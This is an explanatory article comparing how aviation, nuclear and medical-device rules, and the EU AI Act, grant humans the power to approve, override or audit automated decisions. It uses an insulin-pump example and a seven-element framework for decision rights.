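# Human authority over AI decisions: approval, override and audit roles from aviation, nuclear power and medical devices

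## The three roles: approving, overriding and auditing a machine's decision

Human authority over AI decisions is the power to approve an automatic system's decision before it takes effect, stop it midway, or examine it afterwards. Lawmakers and AI companies began writing such powers into their rules only recently, but aviation, nuclear power and medical devices have had them for decades because those industries handed consequential decisions to machines early. An autopilot flies most of an airliner's route, a protection system shuts a reactor down when a measurement crosses a limit, and some insulin pumps calculate doses while the patient sleeps. Each industry had to settle whose decision stands when a human and a machine disagree. Often it is the human's, but in some cases engineers deliberately designed the system so that the machine's decision stands.

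Rules of this kind consist of decision rights, which are written powers to settle a stated question, each with a named holder, a scope and conditions. "The nurse on duty may cancel any automatic dose above two units until the pump has finished delivering it" is a decision right because a reader can tell who holds the power, over which doses and until when, whereas "The nurse is in charge of the pump" is too vague to qualify.

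### One insulin dose

Take a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program predicts where the level is heading, and a pump injects insulin to bring it down. At two in the morning the program settles on six units, which the pump will deliver over four minutes. Suppose the sensor is reading far too high, so that six units is a dangerous overdose. (Too much insulin can push blood glucose low enough to cause unconsciousness or death, and nobody can take the insulin back out. The usual remedy is sugar, quickly.)

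Approval means that the machine's decision takes effect only if a human agrees to it. Here the pump wakes the wearer, shows the proposed dose and waits. If the wearer refuses, the pump delivers no insulin and the error does no harm. But a wearer who sleeps through the alert also gets no insulin, even on nights when the program is right.

Override is a human act that stops, reverses or replaces a machine's decision while the machine is carrying it out. For example, an insulin pump starts injecting a six-unit dose and vibrates, and the wearer wakes and presses stop after one minute. The pump has delivered 1.5 units by then, and stopping it prevents the other 4.5 from being injected. How much an override can undo depends on the physical process. A pilot can turn back after an unwanted autopilot turn, but the wearer cannot remove insulin that the pump has already injected.

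In an audit, someone independent of the decisions examines how people and machines made them and whether they followed the rules. A hospital safety officer who reviews the pump's records a month later cannot change what happened that night, but may find that this sensor model often reads high and get it withdrawn. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which developers monitor performance over many tasks and retrain or redesign the system. A manufacturer's engineer who does this with the pump's records does useful work, but it is not an audit because the engineer is checking their own employer's product.

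*TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), ranks real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect. This is clearly true for a single dose, but less obvious for ten thousand pumps running the same program, where one audit finding can correct every later dose.

Approval and override differ in their default, which is what the machine does if the human does nothing. Under a consent default it waits, and under an exception default it proceeds. Timing alone is not enough to tell the two roles apart. Suppose an insulin pump announces a dose, counts down sixty seconds and injects unless the wearer cancels. The wearer can act before any insulin goes in, but the pump doesn't need their consent to inject. The countdown is therefore better understood as the first stage of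 carrying out the decision, and the wearer's power to cancel as an override.

The safer default depends on which mistake does more damage when nobody answers. A missed insulin dose usually does its harm over many hours, while a large overdose can be an emergency much sooner, which is a reason to require consent for large doses. Stopping insulin when glucose is falling should not require consent, because a person with very low glucose may be unable to give it. Even one small device may therefore need different defaults for different decisions, so a rule that sets a single default for the whole system is probably too simple.

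### Authority, ability, responsibility and liability

A rule that "the operator shall oversee the system" conflates four things. Authority means a person may decide. Ability means the person can decide in time and with the information needed. Responsibility means the person must decide, and liability means the person bears the consequences if the decision goes wrong.

A hypothetical ward shows how far they can come apart. A pump doses an elderly patient overnight at a small private clinic.

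- The senior physician may cancel any dose under the clinic's rules, but she is asleep at home, no alert reaches her, and another name is on the rota. She has authority and nothing else.
- The patient's son is sitting by the bed. He knows his father skipped dinner, sees the dose come up on the screen and could reach the stop button. The rules forbid visitors to touch it. He has the ability only.
- The night nurse's duty sheet makes her responsible for safe dosing. Her login cannot stop the pump, and its display is in a room she will not enter for an hour.
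- The owner of the clinic lives abroad and has no part in treatment. Under his contracts he pays the damages.

Everyone on this ward has a part in oversight, and nobody can both lawfully and practically stop the dose.

Researchers worry most about the nurse's position. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. They argue that an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to change it. The son's position also has a real counterpart. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied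 the algorithm.

Some newer AI rules do separate these. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI directs providers, the companies that develop models and place them on the market, to allocate four risk responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A separate measure requires them to give the people who hold those responsibilities staff, money, information and computing power, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. Assigning responsibility and providing the means to carry it out are thus two obligations, and a company could meet one while failing the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes a framework for AI systems that build, defend and test software, separates answering for a result from deciding it. One named party answers for outcomes at each of the framework's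 five autonomy levels, including the highest.

A person who has enough time, the controls and a display can still fail to oversee a machine properly because of automation bias. This is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alarm, without checking enough. An insulin pump wearer shows this bias by tapping "yes" to six units because the pump is usually right, or by skipping a finger-prick test despite feeling shaky because no alarm has sounded.

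The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When a suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. The same briefing describes HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary began using in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool. This is weaker evidence, since officers would often agree with the tool if they had stopped thinking, but also if it were good. The mammogram experiment avoids this ambiguity because its designers knew which suggestions were wrong.

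Still, the briefing's practical advice seems sound. Where people rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to treat the system as if it were deciding on its own and to set up effective oversight to match. The briefing calls this situation "quasi-automation", a term from the researcher Ben Wagner. Bias isn't the only reason operators fail to object to recommendations they have the formal authority to reject. They may also fear the consequences if the machine turns out to have been right, or feel unqualified to challenge it.

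### Grading how much the machine decides

Engineers have long wanted something finer than "manual" and "automatic". The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who devised it in 1978 for undersea teleoperation, the remote control of underwater machines, as the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. In its usual form it has ten steps:

1. The human decides and acts without help.
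2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to.
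10. The computer decides and acts, ignoring the human.

The consent default is step 5 on the scale and the exception default is step 6, so moving up one step means that a pump no longer waits for a sleeping wearer. Steps 7 to 9 differ only in what the human learns afterwards, which affects what anyone could later audit. The scale does not cover whether a person can stop an action that has already begun, though that is most of what override means in a cockpit or a control room.

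A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. Designers can set the level separately for each task, as *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) notes. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work itself into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a low or high degree. In the insulin pump, information acquisition is the sensor reading, information analysis is the forecast of where glucose is heading, decision-making is the choice of six units, and action implementation is the motor pushing the insulin in.

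This split explains why approval can be a weaker safeguard than it looks. If the wearer approves every dose, they have full authority over the decision, but the pump still does all the sensing and forecasting. The reading on the screen comes from the faulty sensor, and six units is a reasonable dose for that reading. The wearer can catch the error only with information from another source, such as a finger-prick test, and a specification that mentions only the approval will not provide that information.

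Recent scales for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) name each level after the human's role. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts a five-level version by Feng and colleagues. At the first level the user is an operator who directs every action, at the second a collaborator, and at the third a consultant whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences. At the fourth level the user is an "approver", but the agent asks for approval only in specified risk scenarios and otherwise proceeds. Much of the authority therefore lies with whoever specifies those scenarios.

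### Levels for AI in aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, built its levels on the same four functions. Its concept paper, Issue 02 (March 2024), is non-binding guidance for applicants. The paper sorts machine-learning systems by how much authority the human user keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval, where "ability" plainly means permission.

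| Level | What the AI system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Supports a choice, e.g. suggests a radio frequency that the pilot accepts or changes | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction, e.g. continues an automatic landing that the pilot can still abandon | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and shares tasks, e.g. a virtual co-pilot in a reduced crew | Partial |
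| 3A | Decides and acts while a person safeguards it, e.g. a drone fleet whose operator can end one drone's flight | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

The level reflects the most the system can do and, unlike an autopilot setting, does not change in flight. An applicant in doubt must assume the higher level.

The largest step is from 2B to 3A. At Level 2, the user must be able to intervene in every decision or action and remains accountable throughout. At 3A, the user can override only selected decisions, when safety or security requires it and after an alert. If the AI system raises that alert, the user can override a decision only when the system detects its own problem. The EDPS lists reliance on such detection among the assumptions it considers flawed, because a system may register high uncertainty without this triggering a handover.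 EASA leaves accountability at Level 3 for later guidance.

EASA's final Issue 02 distinguishes level 3A from 3B by whether a user is present in the operation. Level 3B has no override because nobody is there to use it. An earlier draft, Proposed Issue 02, distinguished the levels solely by whether a human could override the system. Under the final wording, a system that overrules a person who is present fits neither level well, and conventional automatic systems of this kind have long existed in aircraft and nuclear plants.

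EASA (2026) still used presence to describe Level 3 users in Proposed Issue 03, released in June, calling them "either remotely present, or not present". A blog post on the draft's opening chapters, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), gives the same division, with a human who steps in when alerted at 3A and no human at 3B. The draft also has a Level 0, for systems that process information in the background with no direct user and no link to a decision. A more surprising idea is what the post calls delegated oversight, in which an independent technical system emulates the watchful human. This may well be safer in some operations, but it is not an override in the sense used here, because an override is a human act and delegated oversight would be one machine checking another.

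None of these levels is binding yet. EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. The notice covers AI assistance and human-AI teaming, which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. Level 3 so far exists only in the concept papers. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first part of a two-stage proposal. Comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA had not yet published its responses in September, and a second proposal was to follow, applying the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

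### Why "human in the loop" is not a specification

The phrase "human in the loop" is common in AI policy, but a manufacturer could truthfully apply it to very different pumps. One pump waits for the wearer's approval before injecting, another counts down sixty seconds and then injects, and a third sends an alert to a clinic where one technician watches four hundred patients. EASA also uses the phrase loosely. It separates 3A from 3B by whether a user is "in the loop of operations", although the 3A user may be far away and may do nothing until an alert arrives.

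Disputes about oversight often go wrong because one side pictures an approver and the other a supervisor with a stop button. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* traces much of the confusion to treating the human as a single role, when the roles differ in authority, timescale and competence. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks for a workable role with training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It also suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

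A usable rule for the insulin pump would need more detail. For any automatic dose above two units, the pump wakes the wearer and shows the dose, the sensor reading and the insulin still active from earlier doses. If the wearer doesn't approve within five minutes, the pump withholds the dose and alerts a named carer, who may approve it instead after a finger-prick test. Either of them may stop delivery at any time. The pump records what it displayed, who answered and how quickly, and a safety officer from outside the treating team reviews those records every month. This rule is specific enough for an engineer to build and an inspector to test. If the pump instead gave the dose when nobody answered, a wearer who slept through the alert could receive six units because of a bad sensor reading, and the label "human in the loop" would still apply.

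## How rules grant authority to pilots, reactor operators, clinicians and AI overseers

A complete grant of authority over a machine has seven elements:

1. Holder: who has the power.
2. Qualification: what that person must have learned, passed or proved.
3. Trigger: the situation in which the power starts.
4. Reach: which decisions, machines and rules the holder may overrule.
5. Equipment: the displays and controls that somebody must supply so that the holder can use the power.
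6. Report: what the holder must tell an outside authority afterwards.
7. Sanction: who can punish an organisation that leaves the power out, or a holder who abuses it.

Holder, trigger and reach define the power itself, but it may be of little use without the other four elements, as with the night nurse whose login could not stop the pump. Regulators seldom put all seven in one text, so a short rule may depend on hundreds of pages elsewhere. A drafter who copies the rule into a new field omits those pages.

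### The pilot in command

The best-known grant is three sentences long. It is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, which lawyers cite as 14 CFR 91.3. (The Code collects the binding rules of US federal agencies, in this case the Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA.)

Paragraph (a) makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" over it. The same person therefore has both the responsibility and the authority, and the authority applies on routine flights as well as in emergencies. The paragraph does not mention automation, but an autopilot is part of the aircraft, so the natural reading is that a pilot who wants to switch it off needs nobody's permission. Section 91.3 does not address whether the aircraft must have a suitable switch.

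Paragraph (b) also lets the pilot deviate from any rule in Part 91, the FAA's general operating rules, during an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires. Part 91 includes the duty to follow air traffic control clearances, so a pilot with smoke in the cabin may descend without waiting for permission. Once the smoke has cleared and the aircraft is safe, the pilot must follow clearances again.

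It is less clear who judges whether an emergency exists. In practice the pilot decides on the spot and the FAA can dispute the decision later. Airline captains have broader authority, and the wording is more explicit. *Emergencies* (Code of Federal Regulations, section 121.557) lets a captain take any action that he "considers necessary under the circumstances", which expressly leaves the judgement to the captain. The captain may also depart from company procedures, weather minimums and the FAA's whole chapter of rules. The same section covers emergencies that need an immediate decision from the dispatcher, the airline employee on the ground who helps plan and follow the flight.

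Pilots with broader emergency power have stricter reporting duties. Under paragraph (c) of 91.3, an ordinary pilot who has deviated from a rule sends the FAA a written report only if the agency requests one. The Code of Federal Regulations requires an airline captain to send one every time, through the airline's operations manager, within ten days of returning to home base. The FAA's rule for drones, *In-flight emergency* in the Code of Federal Regulations, repeats the ordinary pilot's rule almost word for word, so a remote pilot has the same emergency power without being on board.

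Section 91.3 thus covers who holds authority, what triggers its use, how far it extends and what must be reported. It leaves qualification, equipment and sanctions to other law. Part 61 of the same title sets the certificates and ratings a pilot needs, design standards for transport aircraft require that each pilot be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly, and federal statute lets the FAA suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate. "The human is the final authority" works in a cockpit because these rules support it. The same sentence in a company's AI policy would have no such support unless the company also wrote equivalent rules.

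### The reactor operator

Section 50.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations lists conditions that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) attaches to every US power-reactor operating licence. These conditions bind the company that runs the plant, and paragraphs (i) to (m) specify who may do what in the control room.

Under paragraph (i), the company may let only licensed operators and senior operators manipulate the controls, with limited exceptions such as supervised trainees. "Controls" here means only equipment that directly changes the reactor's power or its reactivity, which is the tendency of the chain reaction to speed up or die down. Other equipment can change these indirectly. For example, a technician who opens a valve and sends colder water into the reactor may raise its power. Paragraph (j) therefore allows people to operate such equipment only with the "knowledge and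 consent" of a licensed person at the controls. This is an approval right with a consent default, and it covers the actions of colleagues as well as machines.

The remaining paragraphs make sure that the holder of the power is there to use it:

- Under (k), a licensed person must be at the controls whenever the plant is operating.
- Under (l), the company must designate senior operators to direct the others.
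- Under (m), a plant with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift. A second operating reactor run from the same control room adds one operator and no senior operator.
- Paragraph (m) also requires a senior operator in the control room at all times while a reactor is operating, besides the person at the controls.

Under (m), a senior operator must directly supervise while the crew loads or moves fuel in the reactor core, and the company may not give that person any other duties. The NRC's ban on other duties protects the supervisor's attention, since an organisation could easily satisfy a staffing rule with a supervisor who is present but busy with other work.

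*Operators' Licenses*, Part 55 of the Code of Federal Regulations' energy title, sets the qualifications for reactor operators. An applicant needs a medical examination, repeated every two years, and must pass a written examination and an operating test. Before that, the trainee must have carried out at least five significant control manipulations that affect reactivity or power, on the plant itself or on a simulator of it. Anyone who fails must wait two months to reapply, six months after a second failure, and two years after each later one. The Code's *Conditions of licenses* bars the holder from assigning the licence to anyone else. Its *Modification and revocation of licenses* allows the NRC to suspend or revoke the licence for reasons that include false statements and wilful violations. The NRC can also suspend or revoke the plant's own licence.

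### Departing from a reactor's licence in an emergency

A reactor's licence comes with technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the plant may run, such as how many cooling pumps must be available. Section 50.54(x) lets the company depart from these and other licence conditions in an emergency. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no "immediately apparent" alternative within the licence that would protect the public adequately or equally well. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the action beforehand.

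Suppose a broken pipe is draining the reactor's cooling water, and the specifications require the crew to keep the only large tank nearby full for another purpose. A senior operator may approve emptying that tank into the reactor unless a permitted source that would work as well is immediately apparent. The crew need not search for one while the water level falls.

A pilot in an emergency decides and acts alone, whereas the nuclear rule gives the emergency power to the company and requires approval from a senior operator "as a minimum" (paragraph (y)). In 2004, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved an industry template that required the highest-ranking official at the plant, such as the emergency director, to get a senior operator's agreement before departing from the licence. Some in the industry asked whether this contradicted the rule. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements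 When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft issued for comment, answered that "as a minimum" sets only the lowest rank that may approve. If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them. They need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement, although a company may choose to require that agreement. The staff traced this reading to the rule's official explanation in 1983.

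So a manager who has never sat the examinations may overrule someone who has and decide to depart from the licence. A reasonable argument for this is that an emergency director sees the whole site, including other reactors and the evacuation outside the fence, and that two people should not share command in an emergency. But the rule still separates authority from qualification when qualification matters most. Paragraph (i) reduces the problem somewhat, because the manager may not touch the controls and needs a licensed operator to carry out any order that involves them.

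(Paragraph (dd) contains a rarer power to depart from the licence for national security objectives, in an emergency that Congress or the president has established. The senior operator's approval right in paragraph (y) covers only departures under (x), so it does not extend to these.)

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the company must notify the NRC as soon as practical, and at most one hour after any departure from the technical specifications under paragraph (x) of section 50.54. The Code also requires a later licensee event report for such departures. Equipment is the one element largely missing from section 50.54. The NRC's general design criteria cover it by requiring a control room from which the crew can run the plant and keep it safe in an accident.

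### Part 53 and the reactor that does not need its operator

On 26 March 2026 the NRC commissioners voted to finalise Part 53, a set of licensing rules for advanced reactors. Companies may still apply under the older rules (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Part 53 distinguishes an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility", where somebody may have to act to limit an accident, from a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", where nobody has to.

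The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria a plant must meet to count as self-reliant. The plant must meet the NRC's safety limits without relying on human action to control an accident, and the risk assessment must show the same result. The designers may not assign any function required for safety to a person. The plant must rely only on safety features that credible human mistakes cannot disable and that need no manual operation when equipment fails. Finally, the analysis must not find any important human action needed for defence in depth, the layers of protection that back each other up.

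Such a plant uses "generally licensed reactor operators", who, according to the law firm Perkins Coie, replace the individually licensed operators of the older system. The regulation itself grants a general licence to everyone who meets its conditions, so the NRC does not license each operator by name. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* requires the company to make sure that its operators can do the job, including complying with the technical specifications. Under the Code's *Cessation of individual applicability*, the licence stops applying when an operator leaves a post that may involve the controls.

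Operators may still break the rules in an emergency. Section 53.740(h) of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Facility licensee requirements*, repeats the older rule's test almost exactly, but a generally licensed operator may now give the approval. The Code also keeps the one-hour report. A lighter qualification for operators seems reasonable if the plant is safe whatever they do, but the five criteria rest on events that the designers analysed, and an emergency departure is most likely to matter in an event that they did not. An operator at a self-reliant plant may need this power very rarely, and may then need more judgement than the routine job ever required.

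Section 53.740 also shifts authority in two less obvious ways at plants of either kind. Under the older paragraph (j), a technician needs an operator's consent to work on equipment that could affect reactor power. Under 53.740(e), a licensed person only has to be monitoring plant conditions during such work. A monitoring operator can see a problem and intervene, but no longer has the right to refuse the work in advance.

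The other change concerns load following, in which a reactor raises and lowers its output to match demand on the grid. Some demands could be unsafe, so paragraph (f) requires that at least one of the following be immediately able to refuse them: a licensed operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system set to act earlier than the normal one. A machine alone may therefore hold the power to refuse. The monitoring duty in (e) does not apply during load following.

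### The clinician

No US rule makes a clinician the final authority over an automated medical device the way 14 CFR 91.3 makes a pilot the final authority over an aircraft. Any authority the clinician has comes from a professional licence, the terms on which the device was allowed onto the market, and hospital policy.

A state licence allows a doctor to diagnose and prescribe. A federal statute, 21 U.S.C. 396, bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from interfering with a practitioner's authority to prescribe a legally marketed device to a patient for any condition. The doctor can therefore prescribe an insulin pump for a patient outside the group its manufacturer intended. But the prescription covers weeks or years of treatment, and the licence does not specify who may stop the pump's six-unit dose at two in the morning.

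The device's own rules come closer to that moment. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers software that calculates insulin doses from glucose readings and commands a pump to deliver them. The agency wrote it after reviewing Control-IQ, a product of Tandem Diabetes Care, and placed this type of device in class II. That class is for devices that the FDA considers safe enough if they meet "special controls", which are requirements written for one type of device. They cover several of the seven elements quite well:

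- For qualification, the manufacturer needs a training plan for users and healthcare providers, and a study showing that an intended user can operate the device safely.
- For equipment, the controller may in general take readings only from glucose sensors, and command only pumps, that the FDA has cleared for this purpose. It must also keep treatment safe when the connection drops.
- For reach, the label must name the compatible drugs and devices and any group of people for whom use is unsafe.
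- For later review, the device must store its commands, malfunctions, alarms and the acknowledgements of those alarms.

However, all these duties fall on the manufacturer, and none of them gives the doctor, the nurse or the wearer final authority over a dose. The minimum list of stored events also does not expressly include a switch from automatic to manual operation, the event a later reader would most want to find if a human had overridden the machine.

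Commands can also conflict within the equipment. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) lists the risk that a controller's commands conflict with those already in the pump, and it addresses this risk with validated communication and failsafe features. It does not specify which command takes priority. The manufacturer decides that in software and the FDA reviews the result, so much of the order of priority between wearer and machine is a design decision that most wearers never see.

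Insulet's Omnipod 5 has a manual mode and an automated mode, according to an FDA (2025) clearance letter and the summary published with it. In automated mode, an algorithm controls insulin delivery using recent glucose readings. If no readings arrive for 20 minutes, the system delivers at most the preprogrammed background rate of insulin until it receives a valid reading, according to FDA documents reproduced by Innolitics. Before exercise, the wearer can select an "Activity" setting, which temporarily reduces insulin and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL. The wearer mostly exercises authority by choosing modes and settings before the dose, and the clinician influences treatment earlier, through the prescription and advice on those settings.

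Medicare's conditions for hospitals (42 CFR 482.23) let a hospital allow patients to give themselves medicines, under policies that the hospital writes. A woman who has run her own insulin pump for ten years may find after an operation that the ward's policy gives control to the nurse. If she wants manual mode, the nurse trusts the algorithm and the surgeon has ordered an insulin drip, the surgeon's order will probably take precedence. That authority comes from the hospital's policies and the surgeon's licence, and the device's special controls don't cover it.

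Some of this division of authority is hard to avoid. Pump wearers make most of their decisions at home with no professional present, so a rule that made the doctor the final authority would seldom help them. But dividing authority also divides the power to impose sanctions. A state board can discipline the doctor, the FDA can act against the manufacturer and the hospital can dismiss the nurse, yet the doctor, manufacturer and nurse may each have followed the rules that applied to them.

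### The AI overseer

The EU AI Act divides the grant between two companies. Article 14 binds the provider, who must design a high-risk AI system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Article 26 binds the deployer, who must appoint those people. ("High-risk" takes in listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as AI in the safety-relevant parts of many regulated products.)

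Article 14(4) requires that overseers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state, where it does no further harm. The list allows both approval and override, and sets neither as the default.

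Andreas Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring that a human be able to override the system, whether or not one is present. This is a much better standard than "human in the loop". The European Commission took a similar view in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, under which a system remains high-risk if the person added to it cannot in fact overturn its output. Bauer runs a compliance firm and stands to gain somewhat from strict readings of the Act, but this one fits the wording. However, the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" lets a provider argue that a particular system needs less oversight.

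An overseer who is able to intervene also needs the authority to do so. That authority rests on one word in Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority", along with the necessary support. Suppose a company uses AI to rank 3,000 job applications and appoints a personnel officer to oversee it. She would hardly have the "necessary" authority if she could not change even one ranking, for example to put a rejected candidate back on the list. Beyond that minimum, the company decides what she may do, such as whether she may switch the system off for a week because it seems to mark down applicants over fifty, even if the head of recruitment objects. Article 26(3) expressly preserves the company's freedom to organise its own resources when it implements oversight.

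Among the other elements, the EU AI Act's rules are strongest on equipment and much weaker on qualifications. Article 14 requires suitable interface tools and a stop button or similar procedure, whereas pilots and reactor operators depend on separate design rules for their equipment. The overseer needs competence and training, but the Act sets no examination, licence or renewal. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where Article 14(5) generally requires two to verify a match.

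Formal qualifications are also a doubtful guide to performance. Bauer cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians, working in their own field, looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. An authority inspecting a deployer can check that someone was on the rota and attended a course, but Bauer points out that it cannot easily observe whether that person would overrule the system.

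The overseer has no emergency power like the pilot's or the senior operator's. Under Article 14(4)(d), she must be able to reject an output "in any particular situation", so she need not wait for a crisis. But this power applies only to the AI system. Neither article allows her to depart from a company rule or a manager's instruction to protect someone, and neither shields her if she stops the system and turns out to be wrong. She need not report an override to anyone outside the company. The deployer must keep logs, report serious incidents and, when it has reason to think the system presents a risk, suspend use and notify the authorities.

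Sanctions apply to the companies. Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller firms. The overseer has no licence to lose, so no professional body supports her when an employer pressures her to keep the system running.

Reactors are similar enough for the NRC to specify how many people must be in the control room. Lawmakers left more open in the AI Act because it covers schools, banks, border posts and power grids, and no single examination would suit overseers in all of them. As a result, each deployer defines the authority of the person who may have to interrupt its business. Standards for particular sectors could fill the gap, much as the rules on aircraft design (Part 25) and pilot certification (Part 61) support the pilot's authority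 under 91.3.

### When the AI duties start, and for whom

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. Under the new dates, reported in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), which includes hiring and credit assessment, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws must comply from 2 August 2028.

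According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties apply to a listed system on the market before 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The new regulation also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

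Medical devices are in the August 2028 group. An automated insulin controller would be high-risk if its software counts as AI and European device law requires an outside body to assess it. Orrick notes that the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements where a product's own law contains equivalent ones. The final division of duties is therefore unsettled. In a hospital, Article 26 could help by requiring the organisation to name an overseer for a device that several people now control. It would not help someone who wears the device at home, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

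The EU treats aviation differently. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* adds a paragraph to seven articles of the EU's civil aviation regulation. When the Commission makes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. Aviation keeps its own authorities and procedures for assessment and enforcement. European aviation rules must therefore consider the design duty in Article 14, which is in Section 2, but the deployer's duty in Article 26 to appoint people with authority does not carry over, because it is in Section 3. That may matter little in a conventional cockpit, where the captain already has final authority under aviation law. It could matter more for a person on the ground watching a fleet of drones, whose authority EASA has so far described only in non-binding concept papers.

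In the table below, "open" marks what Articles 14 and 26 leave for providers, deployers or later standards to settle.

| Element | Pilot (14 CFR 91.3) | Reactor operator (10 CFR 50.54) | Clinician (automated insulin dosing) | AI overseer (Articles 14 and 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Pilot in command | The company, with approval by a senior operator or someone of higher rank | Nobody named; prescriber, hospital and wearer each hold a part | Open: whoever the deployer assigns |
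| Qualification | Certificate and ratings, under other rules | Medical and written examinations, operating test, NRC licence | State licence for the clinician, training plan for device users | Open: "necessary" competence and training, with no set standard |
| Trigger | None for final authority; an in-flight emergency for breaking rules | Emergency, immediate need and no adequate permitted action apparent | None stated | Any situation for rejecting an output; open for emergencies |
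| Reach | Operation of the aircraft; in an emergency, any rule in Part 91 | Licence conditions and technical specifications | Choice of patient and device; nothing on single doses | Outputs and stopping the system; open for managers' instructions |
| Equipment | Under other rules | Control room, under other rules | Cleared sensors and pumps, safe fallback | Interface tools and a means of stopping |
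| Report | On request; within ten days for airline captains | To the NRC within one hour | Stored record of device events | Serious incidents and risks, by the deployer; open for single overrides |
| Sanction | FAA, against the pilot's certificate | NRC, against the plant's and the operator's licences | Split between state boards, the FDA and hospitals | Fines on companies; open for the overseer personally |

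## Approval before the machine acts

Suppose hospital software proposes an antibiotic for each new infection, and a pharmacist must approve the drug before the ward gives it. The software proposes penicillin for a man who is allergic to it. The rule gives the pharmacist the authority she needs to protect him, but whether she does depends mostly on what her screen shows, how many proposals are waiting for her and what happens to her when she rejects one.

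Like the pump wearer with the finger-prick test, she needs evidence other than the machine's answer, in this case the allergy record, preferably from a different source than the one the software read. She also needs the minute or two it takes to open that record, and refusing must not be much harder than approving. If approving takes one click but refusing means phoning an irritable consultant and writing a justification, she will probably let some doubtful orders through.

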